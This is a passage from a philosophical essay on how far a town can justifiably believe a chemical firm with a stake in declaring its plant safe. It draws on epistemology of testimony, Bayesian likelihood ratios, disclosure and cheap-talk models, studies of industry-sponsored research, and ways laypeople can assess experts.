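Paul Faulkner, who also defends the assurance view, begins from a conflict of interest between speaker and listener that Burge's principle overlooks. In *Knowledge on Trust* (2011), which he summarises in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (2012), by Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, he argues that a listener's basic interest is in getting information, while a speaker's is in being believed, as a way of influencing people. A speaker who served only that interest would tell the truth only when it suited them. Faulkner calls this the problem of cooperation. He argues against Burge that people speak for their own ends, as they do when they perform any action, so a speaker's rationality does not guarantee sincerity, even if most speakers are not liars. Guy Longworth suggests in reply that practical reason may include choosing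 good ends, such as helping people who need to know something. Faulkner answers that this describes people who already live by norms of trust, and that those norms are what needs explaining.

Faulkner uses the Trust Game, an economics experiment, to illustrate the problem. The first player has £10 and may pass any of it to a second player. The experimenter quadruples whatever is passed, so £4 becomes £16, and the second player may then return some of the money or none. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects selfishness passes nothing, and both miss a chance to do better. Faulkner compares a listener who believes a speaker to a first player who hands over money.

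Hawley, in the symposium by Faulkner and colleagues, thinks the comparison between conversation and the game fails. In conversation the speaker moves first, and her choice to volunteer a statement is evidence about her. Also, a player who never takes a risk still goes home with £10 each time, whereas a listener who never takes a risk ends up with hardly any beliefs. Hawley is right about conversation in general, but the town's position is closer to the game. The firm would volunteer its statement in any case, so the town learns little from the fact that it did. And if the town declines to believe this one claim, it loses a plant but keeps its other beliefs.

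Faulkner's solution is trust. When you trust a speaker for the truth, in his sense, you expect her to tell you the truth at least partly because you are relying on her. You also think well of her, so you presume she will respond to your need. This presumption is not a belief, and it doesn't have to follow the evidence as closely as a belief does. Speakers often do respond, because societies have come to value trust and trustworthiness for their own sake and to resent people who abuse trust.

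### Empty assurances

Liars give assurances too. A liar intends you to believe him because you recognise that he intends it, and he presents himself as accountable for the truth. An honest person who knows nothing about the subject can do the same. Since an assurance can come from someone dishonest or ignorant, an assurance alone is no reason to believe anything.

Faulkner sees that the theory cannot be repaired by requiring the listener to have some ground for thinking the assurance genuine. That ground would have to be either evidence about the speaker, which would make the reductionists right, or a general entitlement to believe people, which would make Burge right. Faulkner answers that trust serves the same purpose, though it is neither evidence nor a general entitlement. Someone who trusts a speaker accepts the assurance as genuine and does not worry about lies.

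Faulkner then distinguishes two cases that may seem exactly alike to the listener. In the good case, the speaker knows the truth and tells it partly because the listener needs to know. The listener's presumption is true, it connects her to the speaker's knowledge, and her belief is justified. In the bad case, the speaker is lying or does not know. Believing him was still reasonable in a thin sense, because things looked the same to her, but her belief is not justified. Faulkner calls the listener's reason "justifying" in the good case and merely "rationalizing" in the bad one.

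This explains how a sensible person can believe an empty assurance, and why she learns nothing from it. It is less useful to people who are still deciding whether to believe someone, because they can't tell whether that person's assurance is empty.

A speaker's stake in the answer raises a further difficulty. The listener presumes that the listener's dependence is part of the speaker's reason for telling the truth. That presumption is false of the frightened firm, which is honest only for fear of lawsuits. It seems to follow that the town's trust gives the town no justifying reason to believe the firm, even when the firm's statement is true and well informed. In the symposium, Hinchman raises a related worry, that Faulkner hasn't shown that a listener's dependence would give a psychopath any reason to be truthful. Some people would say the same of a company.

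Faulkner does allow trust to go against the evidence, up to a point. If a friend accused of a crime asks you to believe she is innocent, you may be able to trust her even though the evidence is against her. But thinking well of a friend is part of the friendship, and the town is not the firm's friend. Faulkner also says that where people generally tell the truth, thinking well of them carries "a tolerable risk". Whether a risk is tolerable depends partly on what happens if the trust is mistaken.

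### How much the listener stands to lose

Karyn Freedman's *Testimony and Epistemic Risk* (2014) argues that a belief is justified only if the evidence for it is in proportion to the believer's interest in the matter. Suppose two people hear the same news report that British Airways pilots are on strike. One has no travel plans, and the other has a ticket to London for her best friend's wedding next weekend. The first may believe the report, but the second, with the same evidence, should suspend judgement unless she finds out more. The interest can be purely emotional. Someone who reveres the philosopher George Santayana and hears that he was antisemitic needs more evidence than someone who never cared about him.

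Freedman calls this the dependence account, because justification depends on evidence and the amount required depends on the listener. She accepts that being told something can be enough reason to believe it when little is at stake. But she thinks that even then the statement is a modest piece of evidence, and that Burge is wrong to suppose the listener needs none.

The interest in question is the listener's, and Freedman does not treat it as evidence, since dreading an explosion does not make one more likely. A defeater, by contrast, is a reason to doubt the speaker whatever the listener has at stake. If a newspaper vendor tells you it is five o'clock without looking at his watch, you have a reason to doubt him even if you have nowhere to be. The town therefore faces two separate obstacles to believing the firm, because the firm's stake is a reason to doubt what it says and the town's own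 stake raises the amount of evidence it needs.

Suppose the firm says that its lorries will stop running at ten at night. If that is false, some people will lose an hour's sleep, so the firm's word is enough. But if the firm says that the yearly chance of a deadly accident is one in a million, and that is false, people who believed it may die. On Freedman's view, a single statement would probably not be enough for the accident claim, even from a speaker with no stake in the answer. She gives no scale, though, so the town can't use her theory to work out how much evidence would be enough.

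One odd result of the theory is that a driver passing through could be justified in believing the announcement while the residents standing next to him were not. Freedman accepts results of this kind. A more awkward feature is that she takes people's interests as they are, without asking whether they care as much as they should. A resident who did not mind whether she lived or died would need less evidence that the plant was safe, and a firm could make that belief easier to justify by getting people to care less. If the town badly needs the jobs, wrongly believing that the plant is dangerous would also harm the residents, so they need strong evidence for that belief too, and the theory isn't simply a rule of caution. They may have to suspend judgement about whether the plant is safe, even though they have to vote.

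Many people will disagree with Freedman and feel that the stakes should change what people do but not what they are justified in believing. Suppose two neighbours read a notice saying that the tap water is clean again after a burst main. One wants to water his roses. The other has to make up a bottle for a baby, so she boils the water first. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that she has less reason than he has to think the water is clean. She can think it very probably clean and still boil it, because avoiding even a small chance of poisoning the baby is worth five minutes' trouble. If the danger to the baby also raised the standard for her belief, she would be counting that danger twice.

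Freedman can reply that evidence never settles how much evidence is enough, so something else has to settle it. The way people talk somewhat supports this. In an example from the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, you glance round your flat and tell a friend that the plastic ring she lost isn't there. She then says it is a diamond ring. You would probably now say you aren't sure and had better look properly, which sounds like a change in what you claim to know. A defender of the objection could say that you have only become more careful about what you assert, and that asserting something is an action like any other.

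The objection looks right about probabilities, because how much the residents would mind an accident should not affect how likely they think one is. Freedman is more convincing about when they may treat the question as settled.

The dispute matters for the argument against the town's consent, which relied on the premise that consent to a serious risk is valid only if the person has a justified idea of roughly how large the risk is. If Freedman is right, the possibility of a catastrophe can be enough to make the town's belief unjustified, and its consent is then invalid. If the objection is right, the town might be justified in believing the firm and merely rash to act on that belief, and its consent could still be valid, because people can validly consent to rash things.

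### An interest that nothing has corrected

In all of these theories, a speaker's known stake matters unless something corrects for it, such as an outsider repeating the tests. A reductionist must consider it when judging whether the speaker is reliable. For Burge and Hinchman, it may at least be the kind of reason that overturns a listener's right to believe. Freedman counts grounds for suspicion about a speaker as evidence against the statement, separately from what the listener could lose. Even Faulkner, who allows trust to go beyond the evidence, limits how far it can go.

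This agreement does not establish step 3 of the argument, that an interested party's word without independent support does not justify a belief about the risk. Fricker's approach supports that step, but Faulkner's allows an exception. If the firm knows that the plant is safe, and says so partly because the town needs to know, the town's trust can give the town a justifying reason to believe it even though no outsider has checked. Someone defending step 3 must argue that the firm's stake is too large for such trust to be reasonable. That depends on how much a stake weakens a statement as a reason for belief, and none of these theories provides a way to measure this.

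## How much weight a statement keeps when the speaker has a stake

The likelihood ratio, from probability theory, can measure how much a stake weakens a statement. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that evidence if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should not change people's minds. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the evidence should change people's minds.

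### The same word from two engineers

Suppose the townspeople think there is a 10% chance that the plant has a serious hazard, meaning a flaw that could one day cause a deadly explosion. They ask an engineer, who answers either "safe" or "hazardous". An outside engineer, who gains nothing either way, would say "safe" with a probability of 0.95 if the plant is safe and 0.10 if it is hazardous. The firm's own engineer would say "safe" with a probability of 0.99 if it is safe and 0.80 if it is hazardous. (All of these figures are inventions. Nobody has measured them.)

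The calculation is easiest in odds. A 10% chance of a hazard means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the town to multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of what it has heard:

- If the outside engineer says "safe", the new odds are 1/9 × 0.10/0.95, or 0.0117, which is a probability of about 1.2%.
- If the firm's engineer says "safe", the new odds are 1/9 × 0.80/0.99, or 0.0898, which is a probability of about 8.2%.

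The outside engineer's answer removes most of the town's worry, while the same answer from the firm's engineer removes less than a fifth of it. The firm's engineer may know more chemistry and is right slightly more often about safe plants, but her answer is weak evidence because she would probably have said the same about a hazardous plant. If she called every plant safe, which is the extreme case Dretske had in mind, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the chance of a hazard would stay at 10%.

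Her answer still counts slightly in the plant's favour, because it lowers the chance that the plant is dangerous from 10% to 8.2%. Townspeople who conclude that the plant must be dangerous because the firm praises it are overreacting.

These figures give some support to step 3 of the argument against the town's consent, that an interested party's word alone does not justify a belief about the risk. The town's estimate changes little after the firm's engineer speaks. A town that started with a much lower estimate, perhaps because hundreds of similar plants had run for decades without an accident, could be justified in thinking its own plant safe, but mainly because of those plants' record.

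But the support her statement gives depends on the 0.80. If the firm's engineer would call only 15% of hazardous plants safe, her word would lower the chance of a hazard to about 1.7%, nearly as far as the outsider's would. The share of hazardous plants she would call safe depends on her honesty, the firm's habits and what happens to people who bring bad news, so her stake alone doesn't determine it. The town has to learn about these things somehow, and the firm's assurance that its engineers are candid is another statement from a party with a stake.

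Suppose the town can't tell which sort of engineer it has, and thinks she is equally likely to be as candid as the outsider or to call everything safe. Averaging the two cases, the probability that she says "safe" is 0.55 if the plant is hazardous and 0.975 if it isn't, so hearing "safe" lowers the chance of a hazard to about 5.9%. Someone's word can therefore still deserve a little weight when their motives are suspect.

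### When the firm says "hazardous"

The firm's engineer might instead say that the plant is hazardous. This would be a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker if people believed it. She says this about 20% of hazardous plants but only 1% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Her statement raises the odds of a hazard from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. The same statement from the outside engineer would raise it only to about 67%, because she gives a false alarm about 5% of safe plants. A stake therefore weakens only statements the speaker wants people to believe, and it can make the opposite statement stronger evidence than it would be from a neutral person.

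On these figures, though, the town will hear the firm's engineer say "hazardous" less than 3% of the time. Hearing "safe" from a speaker who is almost certain to say it can't move the town's estimate far from 10%, because that starting estimate has to equal the average of the estimates the town might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is.

People can also easily misjudge what is against someone's interest. Suppose the firm already runs an old plant in the town and wants permission to replace it with a bigger one. Its engineer now calls the old plant hazardous. The firm gains if people believe her, even though this looks like an admission against its interest. If she would say the same about 10% of safe plants instead of 1%, the ratio falls from 20 to 2, and the chance of a hazard rises only to about 18%. A firm can also admit a small fault so that people will believe what it says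 about a large one. The admission is then good evidence about the small fault, but it should not make the town much more willing to believe the firm about other things.

### True results that mislead

A firm can also mislead the town without saying anything false. Suppose a test for hazards never gives a false alarm but misses a real hazard half the time, independently each time it is run. The town again starts by assuming a 10% chance of a hazard. How much a clean result should lower that estimate depends on how the town came to see the result.

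| What the firm did | Probability of this if the plant is hazardous | Chance of a hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to run one test and publish the result, which was clean | 1/2 | 5.3% |
| Ran five tests and published all five, which were all clean | 1/32 | 0.35% |
| Ran five tests and published one clean result | 31/32 | 9.7% |

(If the plant is safe, the probability is 1 in every row.)

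The last row matters most. A firm with a hazardous plant will get at least one clean result unless all five tests detect the hazard, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. Almost any firm with a hazardous plant could therefore show the town a clean result, so the town learns almost nothing from seeing one.

The firm that promised one test and the firm that picked one result from five could publish identical reports. The town could check every number, and an expert could confirm that the laboratory did the work properly, without learning which firm had produced the report. If the firm picked its result from five but the townspeople assume it ran only one test, they will put the chance of a hazard at 5.3% when it should be 9.7%.

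The 9.7% figure also depends on the assumption that the firm would publish only one clean result, however the other tests came out. If the town knew that the firm had run five tests and always published every clean one, a single published result would mean that the plant had failed the other four. Since the test gives no false alarms, those failures would prove that the hazard exists.

### What silence ought to mean

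Economists have turned this reasoning into a general theory. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on direct communication makes one of two assumptions. In the tradition that Grossman and Milgrom began in separate 1981 papers, listeners can verify whatever a speaker discloses, so speakers can withhold information but not lie. The other tradition assumes that nobody can verify the speaker's claims.

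Suppose an inspector has rated every plant from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest and all five ratings are equally common. A firm can show its certificate or withhold it, but can't forge one. If the town assumes that silent firms are average, it will take a silent firm for a 3, so firms with a 4 or a 5 will show their certificates. The remaining silent firms have an average rating of 2, so firms with a 3 do better by showing theirs. That leaves the 1s and 2s, whose average is 1.5, so the 2s show theirs too. Only firms with a 1 stay silent in the end, and the town should assume that any silent firm has that rating.

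The argument works only if the town knows that the certificate exists. Otherwise the town can't tell a firm with a bad result from a firm with no result. Suppose a firm uses the test from the table and publishes a clean result whenever it has one. If the town knows that the firm ran the test once, silence proves that there is a hazard. If there is only a 50% chance that the firm ran it, silence raises the chance of a hazard from 10% to about 14%. A firm therefore has a reason to keep quiet about what it has tested, and sometimes a reason not to run the test.

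Listeners also have to follow the reasoning. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they do, using a simple laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who had to act without it. Senders disclosed what was favourable and withheld what was not, as the theory predicts. Their beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on how they were doing, so the senders who withheld bad news were right to expect some benefit from it.

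The exception for feedback doesn't help the town much. The town approves a plant like this perhaps once in a generation, and it would learn to distrust silence about explosions only after an explosion had happened.

### Talk that nobody can verify

The town can't verify the firm's claim about explosions as it could a certificate. Economists call such statements cheap talk if the speaker also loses nothing by making them. The standard analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a sender who knows the truth sends a message to a receiver, who then does something that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The ranges become fewer and wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

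In a simple version, the plant's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The town wants its estimate to match the truth, while the firm wants that estimate to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, *b*, set here at 0.1. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the town's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

Precise reports stop being useful when the speaker gains by exaggerating. If a plant's true value is 0.5 and the firm that owns it wants the town to believe 0.6, the firm will say 0.6. The town expects this and subtracts 0.1, so the firm says 0.7, and so on, until the town can learn nothing from the number.

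Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose the firm says only "low" or "high", and the town takes "low" to mean below 0.3 and "high" to mean above it. The town then estimates the middle of each range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A firm with a plant at exactly 0.3 wants the town to think 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two words. Firms with worse plants prefer "low" and firms with better ones prefer "high". No firm gains by lying, so the town can believe the word it hears, but it learns only which side of 0.3 the plant is on.

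In general, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*. If *b* is 0.2, the line is at 0.1, and "high" rules out only the worst tenth of plants. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the line is at zero, so every firm would say "high" and the town learns nothing. If *b* is only 0.01, the firm can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges.

In the model, the firm sometimes says "low" because it shares some of the town's interest. An explosion would destroy the firm's plant as well as the houses, so the firm wants the town to be somewhat too confident but not wildly so. If the firm in the original story wants approval however dangerous the plant is, it shares no such interest, and the town would learn nothing from pure cheap talk. The word "safe" from the firm's engineer kept a little of its weight only because of things this model leaves out, such as that some engineers dislike lying and some lies end up in court.

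The model also gives a reason to be wary of precise figures. A firm that gives the yearly chance of an accident as 1 in 1,240,000 sounds better informed than one that says "very unlikely". If nobody can check either claim and the firm has a large stake, the town should learn little more from the figure than from the phrase.

### When several firms agree

If one interested engineer's word is weak, the town might try to collect more of them. Suppose that engineers from other chemical firms also say the plant is safe. Goldman worked out when a second expert's agreement adds anything. Let S be the claim that the plant is safe, and let X and Y stand for two experts each saying so. The likelihood ratio of hearing both of them can be split into two fractions:

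P(X and Y | S) / P(X and Y | not S) = [P(X | S) / P(X | not S)] × [P(Y | X and S) / P(Y | X and not S)]

The vertical bar means "given". The fraction that begins with X is the weight of X's statement alone. The fraction that begins with Y is the weight Y adds. It is greater than 1 only if Y, after hearing or matching X, is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If Y is equally likely to agree either way, the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing.

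Goldman's clearest case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The probability that a follower agrees with the guru is 1 whether the guru is right or wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities is therefore 1, and a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong also adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

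Y can do better in two ways. Y can reach the conclusion separately, for example by running different tests. Or Y can listen to X's reasons, look hard for flaws and find none, which adds some weight as long as Y would have reported one.

In the best case, each chemical firm's engineer is as biased as the first one but reaches her verdict independently. Each "safe" then multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.80/0.99, so a second one lowers the chance from 8.2% to about 6.8%. It would take eleven such engineers to reassure the town as much as the one outsider did.

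In practice they are unlikely to be so separate. Whatever led the first firm's engineer to call a hazardous plant safe would probably affect the second engineer as well. Perhaps everyone in the trade fears that a scare about one plant will bring stricter rules for all of them, or they all use the same faulty method for estimating leaks. Suppose the second engineer also passes 98% of the hazardous plants that the first has passed, and 99% of the safe ones. The chance of a hazard then stays at about 8.2%, and the agreement of a trade association with fifty members might lower it very little further.

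Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field matters more than an individual's financial interest, partly because outsiders find it harder to detect. He suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to people outside the field. If so, endorsements from colleagues don't protect outsiders, because the colleagues exaggerate too.

If engineers from a rival that would gain from the town rejecting this plant examine the designs and still call the plant safe, they have made a statement against interest. The town should give it more weight than all the friendly endorsements together.

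Agreement among experts is not always more reliable when the experts are more independent. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises an attempted proof that it is. Experts who influence one another agree more often, but the influence does not determine whether the extra agreement comes when the claim is true or when it is false. Influence can help, as when two specialists combine their knowledge to rule out an explanation that neither could rule out alone. Ten identical experts who make up their minds separately are rather like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Wright recommends experts who think for themselves and have different skills and background knowledge. So if the town could ever choose its own experts, a fire officer and a metallurgist might serve it better than two more chemical engineers.

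The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate the objection with sensible people who believe whatever a certain weather forecaster says because they know how often she has been right. These people can't forecast the weather themselves, but they may be good judges of forecasters. When they repeat her forecast, a newcomer who knows nothing about her learns something.

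A small calculation shows that Coady is right about this case. Suppose that rain and sun are equally likely, and that a newcomer thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). When the forecaster predicts rain, the newcomer should put the chance of rain at 70%. If a neighbour who follows only good forecasters then repeats the forecast, the newcomer can infer that the forecaster is good and should raise the chance to 90%, even though the neighbour would have repeated the forecast whether it was right or wrong.

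This seems to correct how people apply Goldman's formula more than the formula itself. From the newcomer's point of view, the neighbour *is* more likely to agree when the forecast is true, because true forecasts come more often from good forecasters and the neighbour follows only those. In Goldman's examples, the follower's agreement is worthless because the listener has no reason to think the follower chose his guru well.

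It matters to the town why others support the firm. An insurer that knows little chemistry may still be a good judge of engineers if it has learned from expensive claims which firms' figures to believe. If it insures the plant cheaply, that is some evidence that the firm's figures are sound. Another chemical firm may be an equally good judge, but if it would have backed the plant in any case, the town cannot tell from its support whether it believes the figures.

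### What studies of sponsored research have found

The best evidence of how much a stake matters in real life comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products and other people often study the same drugs. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

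The gap is striking, but it doesn't show that the money changed anybody's conclusions. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already have good reason to think are worth buying. Unfavourable conclusions would then be rarer even if everyone were honest.

The latest version of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) draws on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. For findings about harms, which are closer to what the town wants to know, they had only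 four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

The sponsored studies did not differ from the others on the standard checks for bias, except that they were better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that those checks cannot explain.

In a later review, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant overall link between commercial funding and the size of the reported effect. But trials with a high risk of funder influence exaggerated the effect by 12% on average. They want further research to confirm this, since it differs from earlier findings. If it holds up, the funder's control over the work matters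 more than its payment for it. The firm in the town has complete control, since it designed the tests, ran them and decided what to publish.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders, to account for the possibility that companies simply sponsor better drugs. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of fourteen trials that compared Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to whatever else was in the trial, when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies tend to test more effective drugs, and to test them against weaker competitors, but her method removes both effects.

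The difference was 39% when she looked at pairs of drugs that someone without a commercial stake had also tested, and 83% when she compared only industry-funded trials. One would expect this if rival companies' interests pull in opposite directions.

Most of the difference seems to come from which trials reach the public. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and this was less true of other trials. To estimate how many trials were missing, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered before they began. Her data contained results for only 23% of them. If she could see only one trial in four, and the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials she had found, including them would remove about 90% of the sponsorship effect. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate with large margins of error. Observable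 features of the trials, such as dosage, length and the patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect, though that figure is also very uncertain.

Publishing one trial out of four is close to what the firm did when it ran five tests and published one. Such selective publication also helps to explain why Cochrane's reviewers found nothing wrong with the sponsored studies. The reviewers check how researchers ran each study, and a published study can be faultless even when three others remain unpublished.

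Since 2005, many medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance. Like the promise to publish the single test in the table, registration lets outsiders know that a result must exist, so they can ask where it is. The sponsorship effect became smaller after the rule took effect, and it was smaller in registered trials than in others. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

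None of these figures gives the town a likelihood ratio for its own engineer. They come from a field with regulators, rival companies and university researchers who can repeat a trial. A firm seems unlikely to be more candid where nobody else can run the tests.

### Lies, omissions and honest mistakes

An expert with a stake can mislead people by lying, by telling the truth selectively or by sincerely believing something false. Goldman separates lying from sincere bias, and gives the example of an expert who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain kind of lawsuit. Her future work depends on how strongly she testifies now, and this can distort her opinion even if she believes what she says.

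The town's estimate of the risk doesn't depend on why the firm's engineer would call a hazardous plant safe. The 0.80 was the probability that she would do so, and the chance of a hazard comes out at 8.2% whether she was lying, had looked only at the clean results or had talked herself into believing it.

The difference affects what the town can do. Fines and lawsuits discourage lies more than omissions, as in the case of the frightened firm. According to an article in ProMarket, Merck hid trial evidence that its painkiller Vioxx significantly raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The remedy for such concealment is to list tests publicly before anyone knows the results.

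Neither remedy does much about honest mistakes, which are hard to detect. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* looked at studies that combine many trials to compare several drugs. Those funded by drug companies were more likely to favour the sponsor's product, and the paper lists unconscious bias among the possible reasons, though it had no way to measure this. Cochrane's reviewers found that written conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies than in others, which may be a sign of the same bias. Some of those researchers may have been deliberately overselling a product, but others may have believed that a disappointing number was better than it looked.

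Double-blind trials partly protect medicine from sincere bias. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking which drug, so a doctor who is fond of the sponsor's drug can't favour it when judging a patient's mood. Safety assessments of a chemical plant offer fewer opportunities for blinding. The firm's engineers know whose plant it is when they decide which accidents are worth considering, how often a valve is likely to stick and whether an odd reading is a warning or a faulty gauge. They could make each of these judgements honestly, publish every test they ran and still call a hazardous plant safe. To discover the mistake, the town would need someone with no stake in the plant to make the same judgements again.

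## What a layperson can check about an expert

The townspeople can't check the firm's calculations, but they can ask where an engineer trained, who pays her and whether her earlier predictions came true. Goldman drew up the best-known list of such evidence.

His problem is not quite the town's. He imagines a layperson listening to two experts who contradict each other, and asks whether the layperson can have good reason to believe one of them rather than the other. He discusses five sources of evidence:

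- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

### How the five sources work

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if anyone can. For example, "The valve will open before the tank splits" is esoteric, while "The nearest house is 400 metres from the tank" is exoteric. Experts' arguments rest largely on esoteric statements, and laypeople also can't tell how strongly those statements support the conclusion. So an expert's argument seldom gives laypeople much direct reason to accept its conclusion.

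Laypeople may still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert rebuts every objection while her opponent leaves objections unanswered, she probably knows more. Goldman admits that quick, smooth answers are a risky sign of expertise, because well-coached witnesses give them too. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that debate performance is substantial evidence of expertise, since a quack may do as well as a real expert.

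Goldman refuses to settle disputes by counting the people on each side, because agreement can be worthless, as it is among a guru's followers. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not think a layperson had more reason to believe the creationists.

He treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners award a degree when they are satisfied that a student has mastered the methods and accepted the facts they consider basic, so in a field with a mistaken method, people who use it can earn excellent degrees.

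An expert's interests matter most when her rival doesn't share them. If a layperson knows only that one expert has a clear reason to mislead and her rival has none, Goldman thinks the layperson should trust the rival more.

An expert's track record may be the best evidence laypeople have about her, but they need a way to tell how many of her past claims were right when they couldn't judge those claims themselves. Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (laypeople can judge it too) at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only have guessed whether that was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is. If someone keeps making such predictions and keeps being right, laypeople can infer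 that she has some way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is.

Laypeople can also check whether a repair worked. A driver who can't fix a car can see that it now starts. Success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands. Once laypeople have identified a few experts by their records, they can also trust, to some extent, the people those experts train or recommend.

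Even complete and accurate records of past predictions can mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating a coin's bias. Each scientist tossed the coin repeatedly and could see how accurate everyone's predictions had been. When the scientists also adopted some of the opinions of those with the best records, the community became less accurate and worse at recognising its most accurate members, because it settled too early on the views of a few people.

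### Anderson's checklist

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to believe about a question such as climate change. To do so, they have to judge expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which mainly means answering criticism.

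She ranks expertise in eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a degree in a distant science. Even someone with a doctorate in an unrelated subject is near the bottom. Researchers who publish regularly in the field are near the top, followed by those whose findings other experts build on, and then by the field's leaders.

Her signs of dishonesty include:

- a conflict of interest, such as money from someone who wants people to believe the claim
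- plagiarism or faked data in the past
- selective use of data, or quotations taken out of context
- persistent misrepresentation of opponents

Irresponsible experts refuse without good reason to share data or methods, or announce results to the press before other experts have examined them. They may also go on repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. Anderson imagines a man who says that there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The man repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist. If he had replied, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener couldn't have faulted him for failing to answer.

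The firm's engineers might be at the top of Anderson's ladder, but they have a conflict of interest, which she counts against their honesty. The town would probably learn most by asking whether the firm shares its data. If the firm refuses, it may say that publication would help saboteurs or competitors, and the town would then have to decide whether that is a good reason.

### When all the experts are on one side

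Goldman's method is mostly a way of choosing between experts, and the town has only the firm's engineers, so there is no debate to watch. The townspeople can raise objections, but only the engineers can judge the replies. The engineers' colleagues agree with them, but those colleagues work for the same firm.

Credentials are more reliable when whoever granted them had no stake in the expert's answer. The university that gave an engineer her degree gained nothing from the plant she is now assessing for a town, so the degree is good evidence that she can do the calculation, but not that she will tell the town the result.

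Her stake also still matters, but the town has no disinterested expert to turn to instead, and it can't tell from her stake alone how much less to trust her reassurances.

That leaves the track record, which is weakest as evidence about rare, deadly accidents, the risk the town most needs to judge. If the yearly chance of such an accident is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. For that chance to fall below 5%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. By that standard, ruling out a yearly risk of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 years of operation without a deadly accident. Ruling out one in a million takes about three million, which 300 identical plants would need 10,000 years to accumulate. Forty clean years at a single plant rule out only a yearly risk above about 7%.

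A layperson can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by seeing whether it happens on the day. A disaster would count against the firm's claim to prevent rare disasters, but a year without one doesn't show that the firm prevented anything. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes a similar difficulty with mechanics. If your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Preventing rare disasters is hard to check in the same way, because it is much more like maintenance than repair.

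The town could partly get round this by asking the engineers to write down how many minor leaks and stuck valves they expect next year, and having someone outside the firm count them. If they predict five and there are forty, the town has good reason to doubt their figure for explosions as well. An accurate prediction would be only mildly reassuring, because the accident that destroys the plant may have a cause that never produces a small leak.

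### Whether the checks themselves take expertise

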